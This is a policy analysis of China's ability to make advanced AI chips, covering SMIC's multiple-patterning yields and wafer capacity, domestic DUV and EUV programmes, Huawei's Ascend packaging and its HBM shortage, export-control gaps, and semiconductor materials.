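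Every exposure also lands slightly off target. If four exposures are each off by about 2 nm in random directions, the combined error is about 4 nm, because the total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. The gaps between SMIC's finest wires are only about 10 nm wide, which leaves little room for error. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested, expects this misalignment to cause significant yield problems for N+3.

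Yield matters most for AI processors because they are large, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Take a die of 8 cm², which is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one piece. At 0.1 defects per cm², typical of a mature process at a leading fab, its yield is exp(−0.8), or about 45%. At 0.2 defects per cm² it is exp(−1.6), or about 20%. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 65 dies of this size, so twice as many defects means 13 good dies per wafer instead of 29.

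SMIC does not publish its defect density. Epoch AI illustrates the problem by assuming that 70% of Huawei's small phone processors work, which implies about 0.26 defects per cm². The same formula gives the yield of larger dies:

| Die | Area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | At 0.2 | At 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Kirin 9020 phone processor | 1.37 cm² | 87% | 76% | 70% |
| Huawei Ascend 950 AI chip (one of two dies) | about 4 cm² | 67% | 45% | 35% |
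| Huawei Ascend 910C AI chip (one of two dies) | about 6.65 cm² | 51% | 26% | 18% |
| Near the maximum size | 8 cm² | 45% | 20% | 12% |

Huawei moved from dies of 6.65 cm² in the 910C, many of which came from TSMC, to dies of about 4 cm² in the 950, which depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. At 0.26 defects per cm², the smaller die would double the yield, though each die would have less computing power unless Huawei improved the design.

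The few reported yields are low and second-hand. Bloomberg put the yield of the largest dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, at about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's AI chips to reach a 30% yield by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which relied on an extract posted on social media. For a die the size of the 910C's, 30% implies about 0.18 defects per cm². The formula also somewhat underestimates yield, because defects tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits, which let them sell some damaged dies as slower chips.

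Low yield is a weaker barrier for a government than for a company. A commercial chipmaker with a 20% yield would lose its customers to TSMC. But Huawei and Cambricon have lost access to TSMC, and Beijing can pay for the wasted wafers if it wants the chips badly enough.

### How much SMIC can make

Estimates of China's advanced chip output differ by more than a factor of two. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that China was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably per month. SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm where Ahmad and Wagner work, had estimated SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Part of the gap may exist because SMIC's lines produce fewer wafers than they could process.

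Either number is a small part of SMIC's business. In the third quarter of 2026, it could process the equivalent of 1.117 million 200 mm wafers a month across all nodes, or about 500,000 of the 300 mm wafers used for advanced chips, and it was using 97.3% of that capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's results. SMIC therefore has almost no idle lines and has to build new ones to make many more AI chips without displacing other products.

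But AI chips do not need many wafers. At 0.26 defects per cm², one wafer provides about 50 good Ascend 950 dies, enough for 25 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips of all types in 2026, and SMIC could make the dies for that many 950s with about 5,000 wafers a month. Even the lower capacity estimate is several times that, though phone processors and other companies' AI chips need the same lines. For now, high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei more than wafers do. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would equal about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship.

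According to the Nikkei report, Beijing wants far more, aiming for 100,000 advanced wafers within one to two years, and some sources mention another 500,000 by 2030. TrendForce notes that export controls on equipment make this uncertain. The larger target would more than double SMIC's current capacity for all types of 300 mm wafer, so it is better read as a statement of intent than a forecast.

SMIC is no longer the only Chinese company working on advanced chips. Heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* cites a Reuters report that Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, can now make 7 nm chips and plans to process several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner say the government directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong. Huawei is building its own fabs, and several firms linked to it in southern China are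 preparing to make advanced chips. Regulators therefore have more companies to list, and treaty inspectors would have more sites to visit.

### China's own DUV machines

China's 7 nm chips have so far depended on foreign machines. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the American policy institute CSIS, attributes the chips to DUV machines that Chinese firms bought from ASML before export restrictions took effect. Those machines wear out and need spare parts, so a Chinese supplier would be valuable to SMIC even if its machines were considerably worse.

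China may now be making its own immersion DUV machines. According to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), which relies on one unnamed person, the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group has begun mass-producing them. Two state-owned shareholders founded the company in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion. It has since taken in teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading lithography company, and from an affiliate of a Huawei-backed toolmaker. SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT are due to receive the first machines in 2026. The same source expects the machines to need more testing and says they are far from matching ASML's.

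Aishengna plans to make five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML shipped 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025. Sterling cites JPMorgan analysts who conclude that the damage to ASML will be limited even in the medium term. Comparing the two companies' output is useful to ASML's shareholders, but governments trying to contain China need to know how many AI chips Aishengna's 25 machines could make.

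If each machine handled 100 wafers an hour, well under half the speed of ASML's best, and worked 60% of the time, it would complete about 43,000 exposures a month. If an N+3 wafer takes 50 immersion exposures, 25 machines could process about 21,000 wafers a month, roughly as many as Nikkei's sources said the whole country was making. These inputs are guesses, and machines that align layers poorly could not print the finest ones. But SMIC could use them for the coarser layers and keep its ASML machines for the rest, so even a small number of mediocre machines could add substantial capacity.

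There is reason to doubt that the machines will work this well so soon. China announced a domestic 193 nm machine a few years ago, but Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production (Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). SMEE claims a better record for its simpler dry machines, which have no water layer. It says several have processed more than 10 million wafers at leading Chinese fabs and run more than 92% of the time (Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, published in the state-run Global Times). Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. A good dry machine can print features of about 58 nm, which is enough for some of the upper wiring layers in N+3 but not for the fine ones.

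The domestic machines complicate the case for tighter tool controls. If Congress stops ASML from selling China more immersion machines before Aishengna's are ready, SMIC will have trouble expanding. But the ban will also leave Chinese fabs with no alternative to Aishengna, which will then get the production experience it lacks. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Centre, told Sterling that American controls had already "created a business case for Chinese lithography".

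China is much closer to self-sufficiency in etching and deposition. The Shanghai toolmaker AMEC has developed 54 types of advanced equipment, including 26 etching systems, and had more than 8,800 process chambers running on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). It aims to cover more than 60% of the categories of high-end chipmaking equipment within five years. Progress in these tools helps with multiple patterning, which replaces some lithography with coating and etching. But the thin films in self-aligned patterning need the most precise deposition tools, and foreign suppliers still lead that market.

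### The Chinese EUV programme

China also has a prototype machine that produces EUV light. According to a Reuters investigation summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), a team that included former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025. The team reverse-engineered ASML's designs, used parts from its older machines, and worked under aliases. Huawei coordinates the wider programme, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes.

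By December 2025 the machine had not made a working chip. Its main weakness is the optics, because the team has been unable to get mirrors as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed its own EUV light source. It delivers just over 15 W, and the company says 90% of its components are Chinese. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) reports that the source uses a 1,000 W laser, turns a little over 2% of the laser's energy into useful light, and runs continuously for 100 hours. ASML was already using 250 W sources in 2018. At its current efficiency, Langdao's source would need a laser more than twelve times as powerful to match them.

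Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. The company, Langdao, expects to need three to five years to bring the source to market. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that a light source alone is not a lithography machine. Langdao would still need suppliers for the mirrors, the stages that move the wafer and the systems that align it.

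Experts who spoke to Jo doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade, which seems to conflict with China's target of 2028 or even 2030. But the experts probably mean a commercially viable machine, which would have to compete with ASML's on cost per wafer, whereas China's target is only to make working chips.

The difference matters because a government might accept a machine that no company would buy. A machine with a 15 W source that exposed five wafers an hour and worked half the time would make 1,800 exposures a month, enough for 120 wafers if each needed 15 EUV exposures. At a 20% yield, those wafers would provide about 1,600 dies of 8 cm² a month, or 19,000 a year. Ten such machines could supply a large AI cluster every year. This assumes mirrors as good as ASML's, which China does not have, so optics are a better indicator of progress than source brightness.

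Public announcements are a poor guide to that progress. Ahn told Jo that China may be publicising prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that export restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to domestic pressure on state-backed projects, which have to show results to keep their funding. CSIS makes a similar argument about local governments, which compete for attention from Beijing. The Huawei-led programme deserves to be taken more seriously because its organisers tried to keep it secret, and succeeded for most of a year after finishing the prototype.

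### Other ways to print fine patterns

Several technologies could in theory get around ASML's position in EUV. Some change only the light source. An electrical discharge can turn tin into an EUV-emitting plasma without a large laser, and ASML's first demonstration machines worked this way. But the discharge heats and erodes the electrodes, which made it hard to raise the power, so ASML switched to lasers. Langdao Silex came out of a Tsinghua University laboratory that works on discharge plasma, but its light source uses a laser.

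A particle accelerator can produce much stronger EUV light. Tsinghua researchers have proposed an electron ring that would emit about a kilowatt, enough to supply several lithography machines. The installation would be large and conspicuous, and no chip factory uses such a source. Either kind of source would still require precise mirrors.

Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned stamp into a soft film on the wafer instead of projecting the pattern with light. Canon sells a machine that it says can print 14 nm lines, fine enough for some layers of a 5 nm chip. Because the stamp touches the wafer, it can pick up particles and repeat the same defect on every die. Memory makers can tolerate these defects better than makers of AI processors because memory chips consist of repeated cells with many spares.

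Electron beams have the finest resolution but are much too slow for mass production. The Xizhi machine, which the Hangzhou city government announced in 2025, can reportedly draw lines 8 nm wide, but it draws them point by point. A 300 mm wafer has about 7 × 10¹⁴ spots measuring 10 nm by 10 nm, so a beam that visited 100 million of them a second would take 82 days to cover one layer. CSIS concludes that the technology suits research, prototypes and making photomasks. A Dutch company, Mapper, tried to speed up the process with thousands of parallel beams and went bankrupt in 2018.

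IBM spent years in the 1980s and 1990s on X-ray lithography, which uses wavelengths of around 1 nm. Conventional lenses cannot focus X-rays, so the mask had to carry the pattern at its final size, and such masks proved very hard to make. An American start-up, Substrate, revived the idea in 2025 and said it had printed features of about 12 nm using a particle accelerator to produce the X-rays. It has yet to show it can make complete chips in volume.

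| Route | Finest features | Wafers per hour | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV with multiple patterning | 32.5 nm pitch in SMIC's chips | 200 or more per exposure, with several exposures per fine layer | High-volume production |
| EUV with a laser source | About 13 nm | More than 100 | High-volume production with ASML's machines; prototype in China |
| EUV with a discharge source | Same as other EUV | Low, because the source is weak | Inspection tools and experiments |
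| EUV with an accelerator | Same as other EUV | High in theory | Design and early experiments |
| Nanoimprint | About 14 nm | Tens | Trials, mainly for memory |
| Electron beam | About 8 nm | Far below one for a single beam | Photomasks and prototypes |
| X-ray | About 12 nm claimed | Unknown | Laboratory |

None of the alternatives is likely to produce AI chips in large numbers before 2030. Nanoimprint is the closest to doing so, and a state that needed only a few thousand processors could tolerate its defects. But DUV with multiple patterning would be a safer choice for such a state, because SMIC has already shown that it works.

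### Who could follow China

China had advantages few countries share. SMIC opened its first fabs in the early 2000s and made its first 7 nm chips about two decades later, earlier than most outsiders expected. It bought ASML's immersion machines legally, hired engineers with experience abroad, and had a large home market for its older chips. Its best customer, Huawei, had no other supplier for advanced chips.

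Japan has the strongest technical base for the same path. Nikon makes immersion DUV machines, Canon makes nanoimprint machines, and Tokyo Electron is a leading supplier of coating and etching tools. South Korea and Taiwan have better fabs but buy their lithography machines from abroad. All three can buy EUV machines, so they have no reason to copy SMIC unless they leave an agreement and ASML cuts them off. They could then run their existing EUV machines until parts failed, after which they would have to rely on DUV.

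Countries outside this group are much further behind. Russia has a nuclear deterrent and a strong motive, but its first domestic lithography machine prints features of about 350 nm, the state of the art in the mid-1990s. India's first large commercial fab, at Dholera, is meant to make chips at 28 nm and older nodes. The Gulf states could afford the machines but have neither fabs nor the engineers to run them. All of these countries would have to import immersion machines, and for now ASML and Nikon are the only established sellers.

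That could change if Aishengna succeeds. Chinese fabs will probably take every machine it makes for the next few years. Once they have enough, Beijing could sell the surplus abroad, perhaps with a licence for SMIC's process like the one it arranged for Hua Hong. A buyer would still need years to build a fab and train its staff, but it would no longer need permission from The Hague, Tokyo or Washington. Other governments could then keep the buyer from making advanced chips only if China agreed not to sell.

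## Packaging and memory as a way around weaker chips

SMIC's processor dies are slower than TSMC's, so Huawei puts more of them into each package and links more packages into each computer. The resulting large systems can outperform an Nvidia rack. But they use more electricity and more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the same amount of computing, and China cannot yet make enough HBM.

### How dies and memory become one chip

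An AI processor exchanges several terabytes of data with its memory every second. The wires on a circuit board are too long and too coarse for that, so advanced packaging connects the two through an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with copper wiring and no transistors. The processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit side by side on the interposer, and thousands of tiny solder balls called microbumps connect them to its wiring. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias carry power and signals through the interposer to a larger base on the circuit board.

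HBM uses the same vias to connect memory dies vertically. A fab etches thousands of holes into a memory wafer and fills them with copper. It glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres to expose the copper, and cuts it into dies. A machine then stacks eight or more of these dies on a base die, with microbumps joining each layer to the next. A stack of HBM3E, the generation in most current AI chips, has 1,024 data connections. Each carries 9.2 billion bits per second, so the stack can transfer about 1,180 gigabytes per second.

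Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The manufacturer polishes two surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, presses them together so the insulating material sticks, and heats them until the copper pads expand and fuse. Solder microbumps are typically about 40 micrometres apart, which allows 625 connections per square millimetre, while copper pads 5 micrometres apart allow 40,000. A speck of dust can keep the surfaces apart and ruin many connections.

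### What smaller dies gain and cost

At 0.2 defects per cm², the yield formula gives about 20% for an 8 cm² processor die and exp(−4 × 0.2), or about 45%, for a die half that size. Halving the die helps because the manufacturer can test the halves first and use only the good ones. If it paired untested halves at random, the chance that both work would be 45% × 45%, which is 20% again. A wafer holds about 140 halves, of which about 63 work. That is enough for 31 chips, compared with 13 from undivided dies.

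Some of this gain is lost because the two halves need circuits to communicate with each other. If these circuits take up 10% of each die, the 31 pairs do the work of 28 undivided dies. Some packages also fail during assembly. Epoch AI assumes an 80% packaging yield for Huawei, which would leave the equivalent of 22 undivided dies. A package with two dies and eight memory stacks has ten parts to attach, so even an 80% yield requires almost 98% success with each part.

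A failed package can destroy the good parts already on it. This matters more in China than in Taiwan, because Chinese companies have more spare dies than spare HBM. Splitting a die to save silicon isn't worthwhile if the more complicated assembly ruins too many HBM stacks.

### Huawei's Ascend chips and CloudMatrix

Huawei's Ascend 910C has two processor dies and eight memory stacks (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, 2025). Its predecessor, the 910B, has one die and performs 295 trillion 16-bit operations per second. *Ascend to Science* (2026) gives 379 trillion for each die in the 910C, or 758 trillion for the package. The second die accounts for most of the improvement over the 910B. The 910C has about 77% of an H100's speed and nearly the same memory bandwidth, at 3.2 terabytes per second.

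The next chip, the Ascend 950, also has two dies, but smaller ones that SMIC can make with a better yield. Huawei's published specifications for a 64-chip cabinet imply that each chip performs 486 trillion 16-bit operations per second, over a third less than the 910C. The 950 partly makes up for this by supporting 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which many AI models can use. At 8 bits, it is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 at 4 bits and has twice the memory bandwidth of the 950's best version.

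Huawei's answer is to connect more chips. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech he gave as a rotating chairman of Huawei, said that mainland China would lag in process nodes for a relatively long time and that the company would build large linked systems to compensate. The first of these to become well known was CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Four of the racks contain only networking equipment. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which fits 72 chips into one rack:

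| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| HBM stacks | 3,072 | 576 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | about 180 quadrillion | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | – | – | 4.1 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix is faster overall than Nvidia's system, but it needs about 2.5 times as much power for each operation. This is partly because of Huawei's older process node and partly because of the network. Nvidia can connect the chips in one rack with copper cables, whereas Huawei has to use optical links between racks. These require 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, and each one uses power and can fail.

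CloudMatrix also has over five times as many HBM stacks for 1.7 times as much computing. Its stacks are smaller and older, but each still has to be made and attached. Using many weaker chips therefore reduces the need for advanced silicon but requires more memory, which is what China lacks most.

The system works well for running finished models. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, measured 1,943 tokens (word fragments) per second from each chip when it generated answers with DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese language model. DeepSeek had reported an average of 1,850 for each of its Nvidia H800s. The comparison shows that Ascend chips can work together efficiently, but it doesn't prove that they are faster, because DeepSeek's figure comes from a live service and Huawei's from a benchmark. Training has gone less well. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Ascend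 chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Huawei's next system may be smaller than it promised. Xu announced an Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 8,192 chips for the end of 2026, but Huawei's product page offers configurations of 64 or 1,024. A network of 8,192 chips would also be less uniform than CloudMatrix's. Epoch AI expects distant chips to communicate through shared and possibly congested links, so software would have to keep most traffic between nearby chips.

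Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. TSMC plans to expand its packages from 5.5 times the size of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, so packaging is unlikely to let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. For a compute treaty, though, how much computing power a country has matters more than how it ranks against others.

### Where the memory comes from

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 assumes four sources of memory. The last column converts the chips to H100e at about 0.5 for each 950 and 0.77 for each 910C:

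| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese firms CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) dates from the end of 2024, when the United States announced export controls on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China, according to SemiAnalysis, and Chinese companies accumulated 13 million in total, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Most of it is HBM2E, an older generation that does not fit Huawei's 950DT, so the company has had to keep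 making the 910C to use it up.

CXMT is only just starting to produce its own HBM. It began making HBM3E in small quantities in the summer of 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Mass production should start at the end of the year, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The article describes an eight-layer stack that performs more like the previous generation, HBM3. About 30% of the output survives the wafer stage and 70% of that survives stacking, so the overall yield is about 20%. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) gives a range of 20 to 30%.

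Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM therefore looks optimistic for 2026. Those chips would need almost a million HBM stacks. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip, so wafers that CXMT started in August would not become finished chips until January 2027. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. Huawei was still shipping HBM under its own brand, without naming the manufacturer.

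Prices also point to a shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei raised the price of a 950DT card by 20 to 50% in two months, to over $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, which would give the card as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300. At the new price, it offers about half as much as the B300.

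Smuggling has not ended the shortage. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a Shenzhen broker who said that a stack of HBM3E cost about $4,000 in China by November, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Four stacks at that price would account for over 40% of the cost of a 950DT card. Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship chip will use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. These claims come from anonymous sources who gave no total volumes. But Huawei would be unlikely to ask customers to find their own memory if Chinese suppliers could meet its needs.

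Memory limits Chinese AI chip output more than dies or packaging do. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Chinese fabs could make enough dies for over five million 910Cs in 2026, but only enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for about 300,000. Beijing seems to agree, because in trade talks it asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. Nobody publishes China's capacity for large interposers, so there is only indirect evidence that packaging is not also a constraint.

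Huawei has partly avoided the problem with the 950PR, which appears to use a relative of the memory in phones. SemiAnalysis considers such memory unsuitable for running leading models at scale or for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from large numbers of its own answers. Generating text is slow on these chips because the processor has to read much of the model from memory for every step. But a slow processor needs less bandwidth to stay busy. On paper, the 950PR performs about 625 8-bit operations for every byte it can read, close to the roughly 590 of the H100, on which companies have trained many leading models. Denying HBM to a country with weak processors may therefore do less to stop it from training a model than from serving that model to millions of users.

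China's memory shortage will probably ease. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, could devote 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. If Huawei relies on Chinese suppliers, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times, so slow processors would become a larger problem for Huawei than the memory shortage.

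In an optimistic scenario for China, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 without foreign memory. This would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but roughly as much computing power as the whole world had at the start of 2026.

### Controls on memory and packaging

The American rule on HBM covers stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre and, through the foreign direct product rule, also applies to Samsung and SK Hynix. The government reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei backs HBM memory manufacturing in China to sidestep crippling US sanctions*. But the rule bans only standalone HBM. The government judges a finished package by its processor, so restricted memory can legally enter China attached to a very weak one. Stan reports that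 smugglers use this gap, although they damage many of the stacks when removing them from the packages. The government could close the gap by counting the memory in each package as well as the speed of its processor.

Controls on packaging companies are mainly meant to catch disguised AI processors. Under the January 2025 rule, a packaging company that BIS had approved could clear a foreign-made die by confirming that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. This check works in Taiwan or Malaysia, but it does not stop a Chinese company from packaging dies made by SMIC.

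To slow those companies, the United States and its allies would have to control the tools they use, many of which they can still buy. American rules cover the machines that fill through-silicon vias with copper, but Chinese companies can buy the machines that etch the holes from Tokyo Electron instead of the American firm Lam Research. Epoch AI finds no export controls on the machines that bond wafers, place dies or check their alignment. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of hybrid bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

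SemiAnalysis argues that controls have to cover all of China's memory and packaging industry, because CXMT can send work to other companies. As of September 2025, Washington had not even put CXMT on the Entity List. Two large Chinese packaging firms, JCET and Tongfu, were already building capacity for vias and stacking. Broader controls would require more countries to cooperate, since important suppliers of bonding equipment are in Austria and Germany as well as the Netherlands and Japan.

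### Whether packaging is easier to copy than lithography

Packaging is easier to copy in most respects. The wires on a silicon interposer can be several hundred nanometres wide, a width that fabs could already print in the 1990s. Several companies sell each of the main tools, and Chinese firms have packaged ordinary chips for foreign customers for decades. CXMT's yields are consistent with this, because it loses far more of its HBM making the memory dies than stacking them.

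Doing it on a large scale is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten note that no company matches TSMC's advanced packaging in both volume and yield. Even Samsung, one of the world's most experienced memory makers, struggled to sell its HBM to Western AI chip designers, which is partly why it had so much to sell to China.

Stacking processors on top of each other is harder still. Huawei plans to use hybrid bonding to put two layers of circuits in its phone chips in 2026 and in an Ascend chip in 2030. If each layer of a small phone chip has a 70% yield, about half of all untested pairs will work. At the same defect density, an 8 cm² layer has a 12% yield, and about 1% of pairs will work. Testing dies before bonding would help with yield but not with heat. An Ascend chip produces hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and the lower layer has no direct route to the cooler.

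Huawei has a similar plan for memory. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes an HBM design whose data connections are twice as dense as those in stacks now in mass production. According to Faisal's *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (2026), the design would join five layers by bonding whole wafers. Bonding wafers is faster than placing dies one at a time, but every bad die ends up in a stack. If 90% of the dies in each layer worked, 59% of the stacks would work. At the 30% reported for CXMT's wafers, only about one stack in 400 would. The design is evidence of engineering skill, but Huawei will need much better memory wafers to manufacture it.

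Taiwan, South Korea and the United States already have advanced packaging, and Japan supplies many of the tools and materials. Packaging companies in Southeast Asia can also attach HBM to processors, according to Stan. Packaging alone would not let a country make its own AI chips, because it would still need processor dies and memory. For now, China is the only country outside the American-led controls that can make both, so the spread of packaging helps China much more than anyone else.

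### Power and visibility

Huawei says an Atlas 950 cabinet uses about 100 kW. Its 64 chips together have the 8-bit speed of about 30 Nvidia H100s, so the cabinet uses about 3.4 kW per H100-equivalent. A server with eight H100s uses up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip, and Nvidia's newer systems are more efficient still.

A hidden data centre is easier to find if it uses Chinese chips, because they need more power and space to provide the same computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, which they equate with about 10,000 H100e. Atlas 950 cabinets drawing 10 MW would provide only about 3,000 H100e. A covert project that needed 10,000 H100e would therefore require about 34 MW, plus power for cooling and network switch cabinets. The full Atlas 950 system of 8,192 chips needs about 1,000 m² to provide roughly 4,000 H100e.

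Extra power use is less of a problem for a country that builds its data centres openly. Patel and colleagues point out that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has, and conclude that it is short of chips rather than electricity. A covert project can also avoid the disadvantage if it can get foreign chips. A government with both Ascend and smuggled Nvidia chips could run the Ascends in publicly known data centres and save the Nvidia chips for secret ones.

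## Materials, know-how and the effect of AI on both

Besides machines, a fab needs very pure materials and engineers who know how to use them. Governments have aimed most of their export controls at chips and machines, so Chinese fabs can still buy many of their materials from Japan. If Japanese suppliers stopped selling, China would have to replace products that took those suppliers decades to perfect. Much of what China would need is knowledge, so AI could help it replace these products sooner than it helps narrow ASML's lead in lithography.

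### Four inputs that are hard to replace

A photoresist contains a polymer, a solvent and a compound that releases acid when light hits it. The acid changes the polymer so that a developer fluid can wash away the exposed areas. An advanced resist can contain no more than about one part per billion of any metal. Chemists tune each type to one wavelength, so a resist for DUV machines performs poorly in an EUV machine. Three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, held roughly 90% of the EUV resist market in 2019, according to The Japan Times (2019). SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) puts their share at 97%.

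A good chemist can mix a litre of photoresist that prints well once, but a fab needs every batch to react in the same way to the same dose of light. Most resists also expire within about a year, so a country cannot stockpile them for long, unlike high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies stockpiled.

Wafer makers melt polysilicon at more than 1,400 °C in a quartz crucible. The crucible slowly dissolves into the melt, so the quartz can contain only about 20 parts per million of impurities. Most quartz that pure comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Finished wafers must be flat to within a few tens of nanometres across the area of one exposure, or part of the pattern will be out of focus. Several Chinese companies already make 300 mm wafers, alongside the five firms that lead the market. A customer can check a sample's flatness in minutes, but some crystal defects show up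 only months later, when finished chips leak current.

Fabs use hydrogen fluoride (HF) to etch and clean wafers, as a liquid acid and as a dry gas. The South Korean government put the purity of one Korean company's liquid acid at 99.9999999999%, or one part impurity per trillion. A laboratory can purify a small bottle to that standard, but a supplier has to keep thousands of tonnes that pure through tanks, lorries and pipes, all of which can contaminate it.

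China is less dependent on Japan for some other gases. In September 2026 it began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, which fabs use to form films containing silicon, to pay deposits of up to 99.2%. Beijing accused the exporters of dumping and harming Chinese industry (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). China would be unlikely to impose the deposits if its fabs had no other supplier.

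The mirrors in an EUV machine have the strictest requirements of all, and ASML buys them only from Zeiss. A rough mirror scatters light instead of sending it where it should go:

share of light scattered = 1 − exp(−(4π × roughness / wavelength)²)

A mirror with an average roughness of 0.5 nm scatters about 0.1% of DUV light at 193 nm but about 19% of EUV light at 13.5 nm. Ten such mirrors would scatter almost 90% of the EUV light, in addition to what they absorb. With a roughness of 0.1 nm, about half the width of a silicon atom, ten mirrors would scatter only 8%. A laboratory might polish a small patch this well, but a lithography machine needs several large mirrors with exactly the right curve. To correct errors smaller than an atom, the manufacturer also needs instruments that can measure them.

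A fab qualifies a new material by testing it on its own production line before relying on it, because a mistake can be very expensive. In early 2019, one contaminated batch of photoresist forced TSMC to scrap a large number of wafers, and the company estimated the lost revenue at about $550 million. If a fab wants 95% confidence that a material ruins fewer than one wafer in 1,000, it has to process about 3,000 wafers without a failure.

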